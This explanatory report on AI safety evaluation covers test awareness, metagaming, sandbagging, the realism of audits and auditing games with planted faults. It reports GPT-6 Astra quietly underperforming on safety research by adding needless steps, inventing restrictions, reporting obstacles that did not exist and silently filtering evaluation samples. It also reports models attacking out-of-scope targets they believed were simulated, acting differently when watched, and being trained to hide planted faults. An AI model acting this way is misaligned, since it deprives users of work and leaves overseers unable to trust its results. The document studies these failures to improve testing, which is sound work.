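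Suppressing a model's internal representations of being tested might damage the model and make it misbehave out of confusion. Experimenters can check for general damage by running ordinary capability tests during the suppression. They can also suppress unrelated features by the same amount. If misbehaviour rises just as much, the loss of test awareness explains little of the increase.

These checks would miss more specific damage. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" presumably helps a model to recognise frauds as well as tests. When researchers suppress it, the model may be fooled by a trick that it would have recognised in real use, and so look worse in the test than it is. Similarly, a feature for "AI safety" might carry some of what the model knows about why blackmail by an AI is wrong. To tell whether a model behaves worse because it no longer recognises the test or because the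 suppression removed something else, researchers would need a feature that represents only being tested, and it is doubtful that models have one.

Training is another way to change a model's beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, uses documents about the grader to teach two copies of a model opposite things about what it rewards. If the copies then behave differently on the same task, this suggests that their beliefs about the grader affect their behaviour. This method has an advantage over suppression because both copies have had extra training, so any general damage should affect them about equally and cancel out in the comparison. But it tests how a model acts on a belief it was taught, and a model that formed its own suspicion half-way through a task may hold it less firmly.

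The easiest way to change a model's belief about whether it is being tested is to add a sentence to the prompt, perhaps one naming a well-known benchmark. Anyone with access to the model can do this, but the sentence may affect more than this belief. For example, naming a benchmark can also imply rules about what counts as cheating, and a change in the rules can have a very large effect by itself.

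The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed how much instructions about limits can change a model's behaviour. The institute gave the model simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked outside software projects within the simulation in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. If adding a sentence that named a benchmark produced a similar drop, experimenters could not tell whether the model had become more suspicious that it was being tested or better informed about its limits. They would need a comparison sentence that sets the same limits without suggesting a test.

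### When recognition makes behaviour look worse

The institute's results raise the possibility that a model will behave worse because it suspects a test, whereas evaluators mostly worry that it will behave better. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies. If it attacked outside targets only when it correctly concluded that they were fake, the test would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones.

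The institute did not accept this as an excuse. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated, then acted outside their permitted scope. A model willing to attack anything it believes is fake is dangerous if it is often wrong. The institute was running further experiments to find out how much the belief influenced Astra.

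Testers therefore can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by always adjusting the measured rate in the same direction. A model probably deceives its overseers more often in real use than in a test that tempts it to, but it could break things less often in real use than in a test that invites it to do so in an artificial-looking network.

### A measure of the gap

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the Evaluation Differential as the difference in a model's behaviour between test-like contexts and contexts like real use. For a given behaviour and the same set of tasks, it is

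ED = P_T − P_D,

where P_T is the rate of the behaviour in test-like contexts and P_D is the rate in contexts like real use. A negative differential for a harmful behaviour means that the model does it more often in real use than in tests.

In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and its developer claims that it will scheme in no more than 10% of real cases. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, the rate in real use is

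P_D = P_T − ED = 5% − (−20%) = 25%,

so the model passes the test and the claim is false. Vishwarupe and colleagues call such a claim "ED-inverted". Other claims hold up better. If a model has succeeded at a dangerous task in a test, it can do the task under those conditions, whatever the differential. A claim about how often it will do something in use is weaker, and if nobody can estimate the differential, they would treat the claim as undetermined.

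The definition doesn't mention awareness, so an auditor can apply it by measuring behaviour in two settings, without having to establish what the model believed. A difference between the settings may have nothing to do with the model recognising a test. In a UK AI Security Institute study that Vishwarupe and colleagues cite, models' scores for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question. A test made up only of questions would misjudge how models behave in real use, even if no model suspected it was being tested.

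Vishwarupe and colleagues also prove, with little more than arithmetic, that an average over both settings can't reveal the difference between them. A model that always shows a behaviour in tests and never in use has an average of 50%, and so does a model that shows it half the time in both. The proof assumes data from both settings, but most evaluations contain no real-use contexts.

The paper divides each gap by the typical spread of the scores so that gaps can be compared across behaviours. This could mislead people about rare disasters. If an agent never destroys data in tests but does so in 1% of real jobs, the normalised gap is only about −0.14, which is below the conventional threshold for a small effect. Vishwarupe and colleagues advise auditors to report the raw gap too and to treat it as the main figure for policy.

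To estimate the differential, the auditor writes down the exact claim, builds a version of each task that resembles real use, and asks people who don't know the source of each sample to sort the two kinds. The auditor then runs the model on both versions and removes suspected cues one at a time to see which matter. The scoring rule has to treat both versions alike, or a stricter grader in one setting will look like a change in the model.

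The procedure can't be completed without a realistic version of the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues apply their framework to three published cases but don't estimate a numerical differential for any of them. They conclude that the pattern in the experiments by Apollo and OpenAI matches an inverted claim. However, nobody had rerun the tasks under conditions like real use, and the published results didn't include a usable limit on the acceptable rate of scheming. The framework is useful for identifying claims that go beyond the evidence, but it can't provide the missing measurements.

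### Why metagaming is the broader problem

A differential compares an agent's behaviour in tests and in real use, but if the agent metagames, its behaviour may depend more on whether anyone is watching than on whether it is being tested. OpenAI gives the example of a setting where data retention is sensitive, in which an agent might conclude that nobody is likely to log or review its actions.

Comparing an agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use could miss an agent that behaves well wherever it expects to be recorded. Auditors usually model real use on recorded conversations, so they will find no misbehaviour from such an agent in either setting and will report a gap of zero.

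Metagaming includes reasoning about oversight whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. OpenAI's o3 model's reasoning often left this unclear. It referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" in a single piece of reasoning about how its answer might be scored, and OpenAI's researchers found it hard to tell which one it believed it was in.

A model that recognises a test can also be wrong about what the test rewards. For example, a model being tested on whether it refuses dangerous instructions may correctly work out that it is taking an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience, and so fail because it recognised the test.

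This may explain why metagaming and good behaviour don't reliably occur together. In many of OpenAI's alignment tests, misaligned actions stayed common or became more common during o3's capability training, even though the model reasoned increasingly about how it was being judged. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the rise in metagaming, because in the log-falsification test metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

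Later training, including safety training, did not consistently reduce metagaming. Between the end of the capability training that OpenAI studied and the release of o3, the share of runs with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in the log test, which on its own would have made the problem look nearly solved. The share barely changed in a test with an impossible coding task, from 62.1% to 58.3%, and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the underperformance test.

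The underperformance test also shows that incentives affect how much a model reasons about being evaluated. In the usual version, OpenAI tells the model that it is in an evaluation and that a score above a threshold will block its deployment. In a second version, a score below the threshold blocks deployment. Over training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the usual version, which gives the model a reason to do badly. A low awareness rate may therefore mean that the model had no incentive to reason about the test.

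Metagaming appears to be rare in real use so far. OpenAI flagged and manually confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These rates cover only reasoning the model wrote down, and OpenAI warns against comparing them between models.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reports a narrower measure called oversight gaming. A case counts only if the model acts on its reasoning about oversight in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. GPT-5.4 Thinking judges this by reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that this grader can interpret the text but can't establish what caused the behaviour, so the measure doesn't replace an experiment that changes the model's belief that it is being tested.

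Critics and OpenAI disagree about how to interpret one of Astra's best results, which comes from a test called the ExploitGym honeypot. In this test, an agent works on very hard hacking tasks. A vulnerable service nearby holds a copy of the answer, but the agent has no permission to attack it. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra never attacked the service, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so most of the time. It argues that the set-up is contrived and that Astra probably recognised it as a test, because in at least half of the runs the model reasoned about how it would be graded.

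OpenAI replies in effect that this reasoning was largely about whether the hacking task was intentionally impossible. It does not count a general suspicion of being evaluated as awareness of the trap. The distinction is partly fair, because a model that thinks a task is unsolvable may not have noticed the trap. But a model that expects graders to examine its work has some reason to be careful everywhere, including near a trap it hasn't identified. The critique therefore shows that the clean result has a second explanation, though not that Astra would attack such a service in real use.

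### Making tests more realistic

If models behave differently when they recognise a test, testers can try to make tests harder to recognise. Kissane and colleagues tried this with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents a situation, plays the user and simulates the results of the tested model's actions. The auditor normally makes up the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), the tools and the code, and these often contain signs that the model is being tested.

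The researchers gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. They ran 50 audits, ten for each of five scenarios. In each scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to fix code so that it passed an impossible test, and the auditor told the model not to modify the tests.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge one audit transcript and one real coding session and asked which was the test. The judge was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning on. It compared each audit with 25 real sessions. The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which the judge mistook the audit for the real session, so an audit indistinguishable from real work would score about 50%.

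With the library, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, a better result than with a filter that makes the auditor rewrite unrealistic actions. Real system prompts and tools helped substantially even without real code, and less relevant material worked only slightly worse.

With an error rate of 32.8%, the judge was still right about two times in three. By Santos-Grueiro's theorem, a model's behaviour can differ between tests and use only as far as the model can tell them apart. If no model could do better than this judge, the rate of a given behaviour could still differ by up to about 34 percentage points between the two settings, compared with about 91 points without the library. The actual difference may be far smaller than either limit, but both limits would be higher if a model could detect tests better than the judge.

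The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. How often the model cheats on this kind of task might not depend on whether it suspects a test, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. If about half of the audits end in cheating, two groups of 50 must differ by about 20 percentage points to reach significance, and audits of the same scenario are not fully independent. With the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is known for cheating often, the rate rose slightly in the realistic audits, but the error bars were wide.

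Kissane and colleagues call the result preliminary and suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is, say, 99% certain about its situation. In that case, lowering the judge's accuracy from 95% to 67% might have no effect on the tested model.

A realistic environment also didn't make an implausible scenario convincing. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. Even with the library, audits using this scenario had a win rate near 0% against a mix of real coding sessions and real chats, some of them harmful or unusual. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and believable raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the library to the rewritten scenario raised it only to 19.3%.

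The behaviours that worry people most occur in extreme situations, which may look like tests even when they are real. This seriously limits safety testing. When the judge compared pairs of real conversations, it tended to pick the harmful ones as tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias, so the same scenario may look artificial to one model and ordinary to another.

The findings are also limited to coding agents, as the researchers failed to make chat audits more realistic. The real sessions used for comparison came from the first author's own work and mostly involved lower stakes than the audits, so the judge could sometimes have identified the test by picking the more dramatic transcript. Simulations that start from real tasks seem to get closer to real use. In OpenAI's simulation based on internal coding work, a judge mistook GPT-6 Astra's simulated continuation for the real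 one 42.6% of the time, although the judge and the comparison differed from those used for the audits.

### Why realism wears out

Kissane and colleagues found that judges from different developers varied widely in how well they detected the same audits, so a win rate depends on both the scenario and the judge. A developer that tests a new model with last year's scenarios can't assume that last year's win rate still applies, because the new model may recognise scenarios that earlier models did not.

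Test scenarios can also become easier to recognise over time. If testers publish a library of system prompts and codebases, later models may train on it, and the presence of that material could become a sign of a test. The tools and standing instructions that coding agents have in real use may also change within months, and an audit that copies the old ones will look out of date.

OpenAI notes that developers turn misbehaviour they catch in real use into new evaluations and then try to improve their models' scores. A model that misbehaves only when it correctly judges that nobody is watching is never caught, so this process doesn't correct it. Over several rounds, developers could end up selecting for models that are good at judging when someone is watching.

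In the tests by Kissane and colleagues, the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 built more realistic audits than the smaller Haiku 4.5, so testers won't necessarily fall behind as models get better at recognising tests. But they need to measure realism again for each model they test, preferably with a judge at least as capable as that model. If a set of audits had a win rate of 33% with the old judge but only 5% with the new one, good behaviour in those audits is now much weaker evidence, even if the model's score hasn't changed.

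## Experiments on whether a low score shows low ability

For a developer trying to rule out a dangerous capability, the 12% on hacking questions in the earlier example is reassuring only if a model that could carry out attacks would have scored much higher on the same test. Apart from chance, a capable model might score low for four reasons.

| Explanation | What happens in the test | What should raise the score |
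|---|---|---|
| Weak harness | The model lacks a tool or loses track of what it has found | Better tools and memory |
| Too small a budget | The run ends before the model has finished | More tokens, time or attempts |
| Refusal | The model declines, or gives only vague help | A version trained to refuse less |
| Sandbagging | The model underperforms strategically | Removing its reason to do so, or training it to perform |

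Several of these causes of a low score can occur at once, so fixing one may leave the score unchanged. A model allowed 100 million tokens still fails if it refuses at the first step. The evidence is best for harnesses and budgets, because testers can freely change both and see whether the score changes.

### Tools, memory and tokens

A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. An attack on a simulated network soon produces more text than fits, including scan results, error messages and stolen passwords. A harness with compaction summarizes the earlier work when the window fills up, and the model continues from the summary. Compaction improved GPT-5.5's results on OpenAI's cyber ranges, so a tester who left it out would have mistaken a fault in the harness for a limit of the model.

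In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that each summary produced by compaction can lose details, such as why an earlier repair failed. Its Codex coding software now has an experimental alternative, in which Astra keeps notes and can search its earlier context windows. OpenAI presents this as a help with long coding jobs, but long simulated attacks make similar demands on memory. A harness that suited GPT-5.5 may therefore limit Astra's performance.

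Token budgets can matter just as much. When the UK AI Security Institute made the budget ten times larger, performance rose by up to 59%. Because that was the largest gain, testers can't use it to correct scores from other tests. In its tests of GPT-5.5, the institute allowed 50 million tokens for each attempt at a narrow task and 100 million for a cyber range. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, performance kept rising up to both limits.

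If a model's score is still rising as it gets more tokens, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Suppose a model completes 10 steps of a simulated attack with 10 million tokens, 13 with 30 million and 16 with 100 million. These results show that it can complete at least 16 steps, but not whether more tokens would get it to step 17 or through the whole attack. If the score had stopped rising at 16, the tester would have found the model's limit with that harness only, because a model can also stall when its memory fails.

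The number of attempts is also part of the budget. OpenAI counts one of its cyber ranges as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials. If the trials are independent, a model with a 10% chance of success on each has an 81% chance of passing. The test can still miss rarer abilities, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 16 trials. Chance might explain why GPT-5.4 Thinking failed a firewall scenario that both the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex and the later GPT-5.5 passed.

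OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate, because an attacker who can afford many attempts may not mind failing most of them. In the UK institute's tests, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. If the true success rate is 10%, an attacker needs ten attempts on average. But one success in ten is compatible with true rates from about 0.3% to 45%, so the average could be from about two attempts to about 400. The cost can also change quickly between models. On long attack scenarios run by Irregular, a security testing company, GPT-5.5's cost per success was lower than GPT-5.4's by a factor of 2.7.

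These results are lower bounds only for the simulated task. The institute noted that its ranges leave out defensive tools that real networks often have. A model could therefore do better on the range than its score shows if given more tokens, but worse than its score suggests against a well-defended company.

### When to keep the harness fixed

If testers looked for the best harness for each model, models would be harder to compare, because a higher score might come from a better harness. METR therefore uses the same tasks, scoring method and small set of harnesses for all the models in a batch when it estimates time horizons. When it added tasks and moved to different testing software, it reran models with the new tasks and software. This makes a difference between two of its estimates more likely to reflect the models themselves.

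A shared harness is unsuitable for measuring the limit of a model's ability. Suppose models A and B score 30% and 40% in a shared harness, but 70% and 50% in the harness that suits each best. The shared test correctly shows that B does better under those conditions. But a developer who took these shared scores as the limits of the models' abilities would underestimate A by at least 40 points and wrongly conclude that B could do more damage when used by experts.

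This affects the practice of judging a new model safe because it scores no higher than an older one already in use. If the harness was designed around the older model, the new one may score lower only because the harness doesn't suit it. OpenAI suggests choosing a fixed set of harnesses in advance, which reduces this risk. It considers it ideal to build a custom harness for every task and model to draw out ability, but impractical.

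### Refusals

Refusals distort a model's score, but testers can count them. Suppose a model answers 60 of 500 hacking questions correctly, refuses 200 and gets the other 240 wrong. It scores 12% overall and 20% on the questions it attempted. If it could have answered every question it refused correctly, it would have scored 52% without refusals. Testers can't assume that it would have got 20% of the refused questions right, because a model is most likely to refuse the most dangerous questions, which may be harder or easier than the rest. OpenAI recommends that reports state how many samples refusals affected, which would let readers calculate the range of possible scores, in this case 12% to 52%.

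A model can also answer a question but leave out what would make the answer useful. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested versions of GPT-5.5 and found that they recognised high-risk prompts and gave short, general directions instead of detailed practical help. SecureBio didn't treat this as a lack of ability. It had not systematically tested whether users could get round the safeguards, so it concluded that the models' potential to help experts plan remained a critical concern.

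OpenAI gave the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a version of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals. In cyber tests, CAISI's experts used the launch version and switched to the reduced-refusal version when the model refused. In biology, CAISI found no broad increase in dangerous capability over a helpful-only version of GPT-5. If it had tested only the ordinary GPT-5.5, refusals alone could have hidden an increase. However, the reduced-refusal version may still refuse some requests, and the training that removes refusals may not remove a milder reluctance that never shows up as a refusal.

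### Giving a model a reason to fail

A sandbagging model gives wrong answers that look like honest mistakes, so testers can't detect it by counting refusals. Apollo Research tests for sandbagging by asking similar questions under two conditions. In the first, the model is told that a high score might lead its developers to remove the ability through further training or block the model's release. In the second, it has no such reason to do badly. If the score drops only in the first condition, a lack of skill can't explain the drop.

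*Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to keep its capabilities so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly in two versions of a question-and-answer test, with and without an incentive to sandbag. It scored 99.6% in a further test that gave it a reason to score below 50%. Apollo Research said that GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model it had tested that did not sandbag on any of these tasks.

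The model's written reasoning makes this result harder to interpret. In the test with the 99.6% score, 52% of the samples with the incentive showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none of those without it. In some samples, the model identified it as a test of sandbagging or deception. The test requires the incentive, but the incentive seems to have made the model suspect that it was being tested. A model that recognises a sandbagging test and tries to pass it will answer correctly, as an honest model would.

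However, stated suspicion can't account for most of the result. Only 0.4% of the answers were wrong. Even if all of these came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of suspicion, the model would have been right in 99.2% of those samples. Suspicion the model didn't write down could still explain the result, and the previous section showed that such suspicion can be common.

The test also has a narrow scope, despite its near-perfect scores. Apollo could detect underperformance because it already knew that GPT-5.5 could answer the questions. In a real test for a dangerous capability, nobody knows what the model would score if it tried its best. The model may also hold back for reasons that the testers didn't think to include as incentives.

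Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, on thezvi, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on one level of OpenAI's biological tests, and says he worries about sandbagging. Chance or a poorly fitting harness could equally cause a slight fall. Without a second condition for comparison, the scores do little to show which explanation is right.

### The same work under two descriptions

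OpenAI had a second condition when it investigated complaints about GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. Some of its researchers had noticed that, on safety work, the model added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to a different model.

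OpenAI published the experiment that followed on 4 November, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 describes it in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. The researchers built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in variable and function names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like AI safety research and the other like work on improving AI capabilities. They then scored the solutions against a hidden list of items that a full solution would include.

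Astra completed about 16% of the items when the task looked like capabilities work and about 10%, or almost 40% fewer, when it looked like safety research. The technical content was the same, so a lack of skill is a poor explanation for the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, showed essentially no gap on the same comparison, which suggests that the safety wording did not make the code harder to follow.

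OpenAI then removed certain runs, step by step, to see which of them produced the gap.

| Runs included | Gap |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Open refusals removed | 5 points |
| Runs with a written decision to withhold help also removed | 4.7 points |
| Runs with even brief written ethical doubt also removed | 0.75 points |

Counting refusals would therefore have revealed only a small part of the problem, and searching the reasoning for a decision to hold back would have added very little. Ethical doubt was closely associated with the lost work, but dropping runs according to what the model wrote doesn't prove that doubt caused the loss, because the two groups are then no longer matched. The tasks that raised doubts might have been the ones where the safety wording mattered most for some other reason.

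The same pattern appeared in ordinary work by OpenAI's staff. According to OpenAI's post, as quoted by thezvi, Astra's reasoning contained a written decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. It contained ethical doubt in 7.9% of safety and alignment requests and 2.9% of capabilities requests. The two sets of requests were not matched, so part of the difference could come from the kind of work involved. OpenAI treats the 0.25% as a possible lower bound because most of the lost work in the experiment came without a written decision.

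### Whether Astra was sandbagging

Astra clearly did less than it could, but OpenAI cautions that it has not shown the underperformance was strategic, as sandbagging requires. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, offers a simpler explanation: the model treats such tasks as "sketchy" but avoids refusing openly. The gap grew by half when the researchers added an instruction to be careful, which supports his explanation. Overcaution would account for that increase, whereas a model trying to hide its ability would have no obvious reason to respond this way.

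The model's training history is also consistent with an accidental cause. IT之家 reports that the gap was almost zero at the start of Astra's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a grader rewards good attempts, and grew to 6 points as training continued. In some tests, one of the graders rated quietly reduced help higher than an open refusal or full help. OpenAI has not established that this grader caused the behaviour.

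OpenAI also searched many of Astra's reasoning records and found no sign that it was hiding its abilities, trying to influence decisions about its release, or strategically obstructing safety research. This is weaker evidence than it would be for an older model, because OpenAI reported in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the model could underperform without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. If Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company wrote in a passage quoted by Transformer, "we would likely be unable to catch it." OpenAI therefore does not rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

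The score is too low whether the model is overcautious or strategic, but the motive affects the choice of remedy. Changing the wording or training the model to refuse less should reduce overcaution. A strategic model might respond to neither, or only when it saw an advantage in responding.

The study covered research coding. Nobody has shown a similar loss of performance on tests of dangerous capabilities, but there is reason to suspect one. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, thinks that models do badly on safety research because it resembles work they have learned to refuse, though not closely enough for them to refuse it outright. Questions about pathogens or hacking resemble such work even more. Testers could check by giving the model matched tasks that need the same skills but look harmless, although this is easier for programming than for biology, where the dangerous subject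 is often part of the skill.

The problem can also occur in the software that does the testing. IT之家 reports that Astra sometimes filtered out some of the samples in a safety evaluation without clearly telling the user why. The Russian business outlet Инк reports a case in which Astra excluded a source that described violence. If a developer uses such a model to build or run a test, a different model may get a reassuring result because material was left out.

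### Training the model to perform

Testers can also use fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, to check whether a model is holding back. They collect tasks with correct solutions, train a copy of the model on some of them and test it on the rest. Training should overcome reluctance faster than it teaches a missing skill. If 50 worked examples raise the score on unseen hacking questions from 12% to 60%, they can hardly have taught the model that much network security, so it must have known much of it already.

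With 50,000 examples, the same rise in score would be ambiguous, because the training could have taught the skill. As a control, testers can give identical training to another model that started with the same score and that they have good reason to think was not holding back. If both models improve equally, the training probably taught them something. If only the suspect model improves, it was probably holding back.

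OpenAI ran a related experiment on Astra after finding that one training dataset made models more likely to invent restrictions on what they were permitted to do and to stop work on safety grounds. When it subtracted the changes this dataset had made to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), Astra completed more of the safety work and the gap between the two framings disappeared. This is good evidence that Astra was able to do the work it had left undone. It doesn't prove that the dataset caused the behaviour, because subtracting weight changes is not a normal part of training and may alter other things in the model. Further experiments also failed to show that the dataset alone could explain the behaviour.

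Fine-tuning can fail to reveal an ability that a model has. If the worked solutions are poorer than what the model could produce, it may learn to imitate them and perform only at their level. This is a serious problem for the most advanced capabilities, where there may be no expert solutions to copy. Testers can instead reward the model's own successes, but if it never succeeds, for whatever reason, there is nothing to reward and the score doesn't improve.

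The model may also learn to cooperate only on tasks like those it was trained on. A copy trained on short questions might answer all of them as well as it can and still hold back during a long attack on a network. Fine-tuning also doesn't fix a weak harness or a small token budget, so a fully cooperative model can still score low because it ran out of tokens. Outside testers can run the check only if the developer lets them train the model.

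If a model's score stays low after fine-tuning, the model is more likely to have low ability. How much more likely depends on how often fine-tuning raises the score of a model that was scoring below its ability. Testers can measure this only on models whose true ability they know, so they need models in which someone has deliberately hidden an ability.

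## Trials with faults planted on purpose

Researchers who train a fault into a model know what an auditor should find, so they can count how often the auditor misses it. They usually call such a model a "model organism", by analogy with laboratory animals. In an auditing game, one team plants the fault and another looks for it without knowing what it is.

### How an auditing game works

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, and Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe the procedure in detail. Between them, their trials include these steps:

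1. The planting team chooses a fault. It may show in most replies, like flattery, or only in certain situations, like a bias that appears when users discuss a particular law.
2. The team trains the fault in, for example with conversations in which an assistant already behaves that way, or with invented documents that describe the model as having the fault.
3. It checks that the fault is there. Otherwise a failed planting would look like a miss by the auditors.
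4. It trains the model not to admit the fault. An automated questioner tries to extract confessions, another model rewrites the answers that gave the fault away, and the team trains the model on the rewritten answers.
5. It mixes in sound models and hands over the whole set without saying which is which.
6. The organisers fix the time limit and the auditors' access, which may be chat alone or may include the model's internals or permission to train it.
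7. The auditors commit to their conclusions, and the organisers count the faults they found and the sound models they wrongly flagged.

Many trials do not train the faulty models to avoid confessing, or do not include any models without planted faults. A trial that skips the training covers only faults that the model has not been trained to hide. If every model in a trial has a planted fault, the trial cannot measure the false-alarm rate, and an auditor who flagged every model would get a perfect score.

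### Human teams and auditing agents

Anthropic's first auditing game, in 2025, used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. Researchers trained it to pursue reward hacking as an objective and to conceal this. Three of four human teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. All four teams examined the same model, so the result shows only that skilled people could find this fault, not that audits find 75% of faults.

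Human auditors are scarce, and they can't replay a game once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built auditing agents, language models that question a suspect model and use tools to examine it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that one agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

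If the attempts were independent, four would be enough for a 43% chance of at least one success. So the parallel agents probably missed the same things, or the combining step left out some correct findings.

### A game the auditors lost

The UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, a research organisation, ran a game about sandbagging. The planting team trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. Each version had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password, to show that it still had the ability. The team also supplied three models with no planted fault and made them look suspicious with harmless oddities, such as double negatives.

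The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the models' internal activity. To win, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and at most 50% to each sound one, and support every accusation with evidence the referee found clear. They caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

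The sandbagging models were hard to detect because the team that planted the faults had trained them to imitate a weaker model's answers, so they made the mistakes a weaker model would make. Probes detected them better than reading transcripts did, but double negatives caused false positives.

The game also tested the fine-tuning check from the previous section. Training on a single correct answer from the same test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Training against refusals or on tests where the models weren't holding back didn't. Training on a single answer sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove sandbagging. This matters less to a tester who only wants to know how dangerous a model is, because what counts then is the score after training. Taylor and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may recover hidden abilities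 more easily from a password-locked model than from one that sandbags for its own reasons.

### Fifty-six models with known faults

Two sandbagging models are too few to estimate sensitivity. AuditBench provides 56 models with planted faults, all trained from Llama 3.3 70B and each with one of 14 faults. The faults include subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

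Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each fault. They planted it with either 3,000 example conversations, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents. They then trained the model against confessing by showing it only answers that did not reveal the fault, and in two of the four versions they also penalised confessions.

The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It writes 25,000 tokens while investigating a model, then lists ten guesses at the fault, and another model judges whether any of them is right. The agent can always chat with the model it is investigating, and in most configurations it also gets one other tool. It makes 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

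The suspect model learned to hide its fault while answering as an assistant, and three of the tools exploit this. Prefilling forces the first words of its reply. User sampling makes it write the user's next message. Text completion removes the chat format, so the model continues a piece of text. The agent can write the inputs for these tools itself, or a helper model can generate up to 100 varied inputs at a time.

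| What the agent had besides chat | Faults identified |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, by hand | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Summaries of audits by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

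Tools that look inside the model helped less than the best prompting tools, but they did help with some faults. One such tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks internal activity into features that people can label. It raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 attempts to 8 of 16 on one version of a model biased against AI regulation.

How researchers planted a fault mattered about as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all tools, the agent identified 51.3% of faults in the easiest group of models, which had learned the faults from documents and had only seen discreet answers. It identified 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned them from conversations and received penalties for confessing. In that group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion with a helper succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents and, by implication,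 only about 31% of the time on the others. It probably does better on models trained on documents because it gets them to reproduce the documents that taught them the fault, and a fault that arose in some other way would have no such documents.

Sheshadri and colleagues also refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models. None of those 12 had been penalized for confessing, which may explain some of the tools' poor results on the models that had been.

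### Good tools in the hands of an agent

AuditBench shows that a tool can produce useful evidence without helping the agent, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". Sometimes the agent never uses the tool, as happened in two-thirds of the attempts that offered manual text completion.

Tools can also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. When it had Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the suspect about a third as often as usual, and in half of those attempts it used the questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. As a result, it found a fault concerning animal welfare in 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 of 64 using chat alone. The summaries helped with another fault, a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, which the agent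 found in 41 of 64 attempts instead of 17.

In other cases the agent saw the evidence but misread it. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

To validate an audit, a developer therefore has to test the whole procedure, including the model that runs the agent, and repeat the trial whenever that model is replaced. Having an expert check that the audit's tools reveal useful clues is not enough.

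AuditBench's success rates aren't quite sensitivities either. The set has no models without a planted fault, so it can't show how often the agent would report a fault where none was planted. The agent also gets ten guesses, so it has some chance of naming a common fault, such as flattery, without having learned much. And the 56 models share 14 faults, so they don't provide 56 independent tests.

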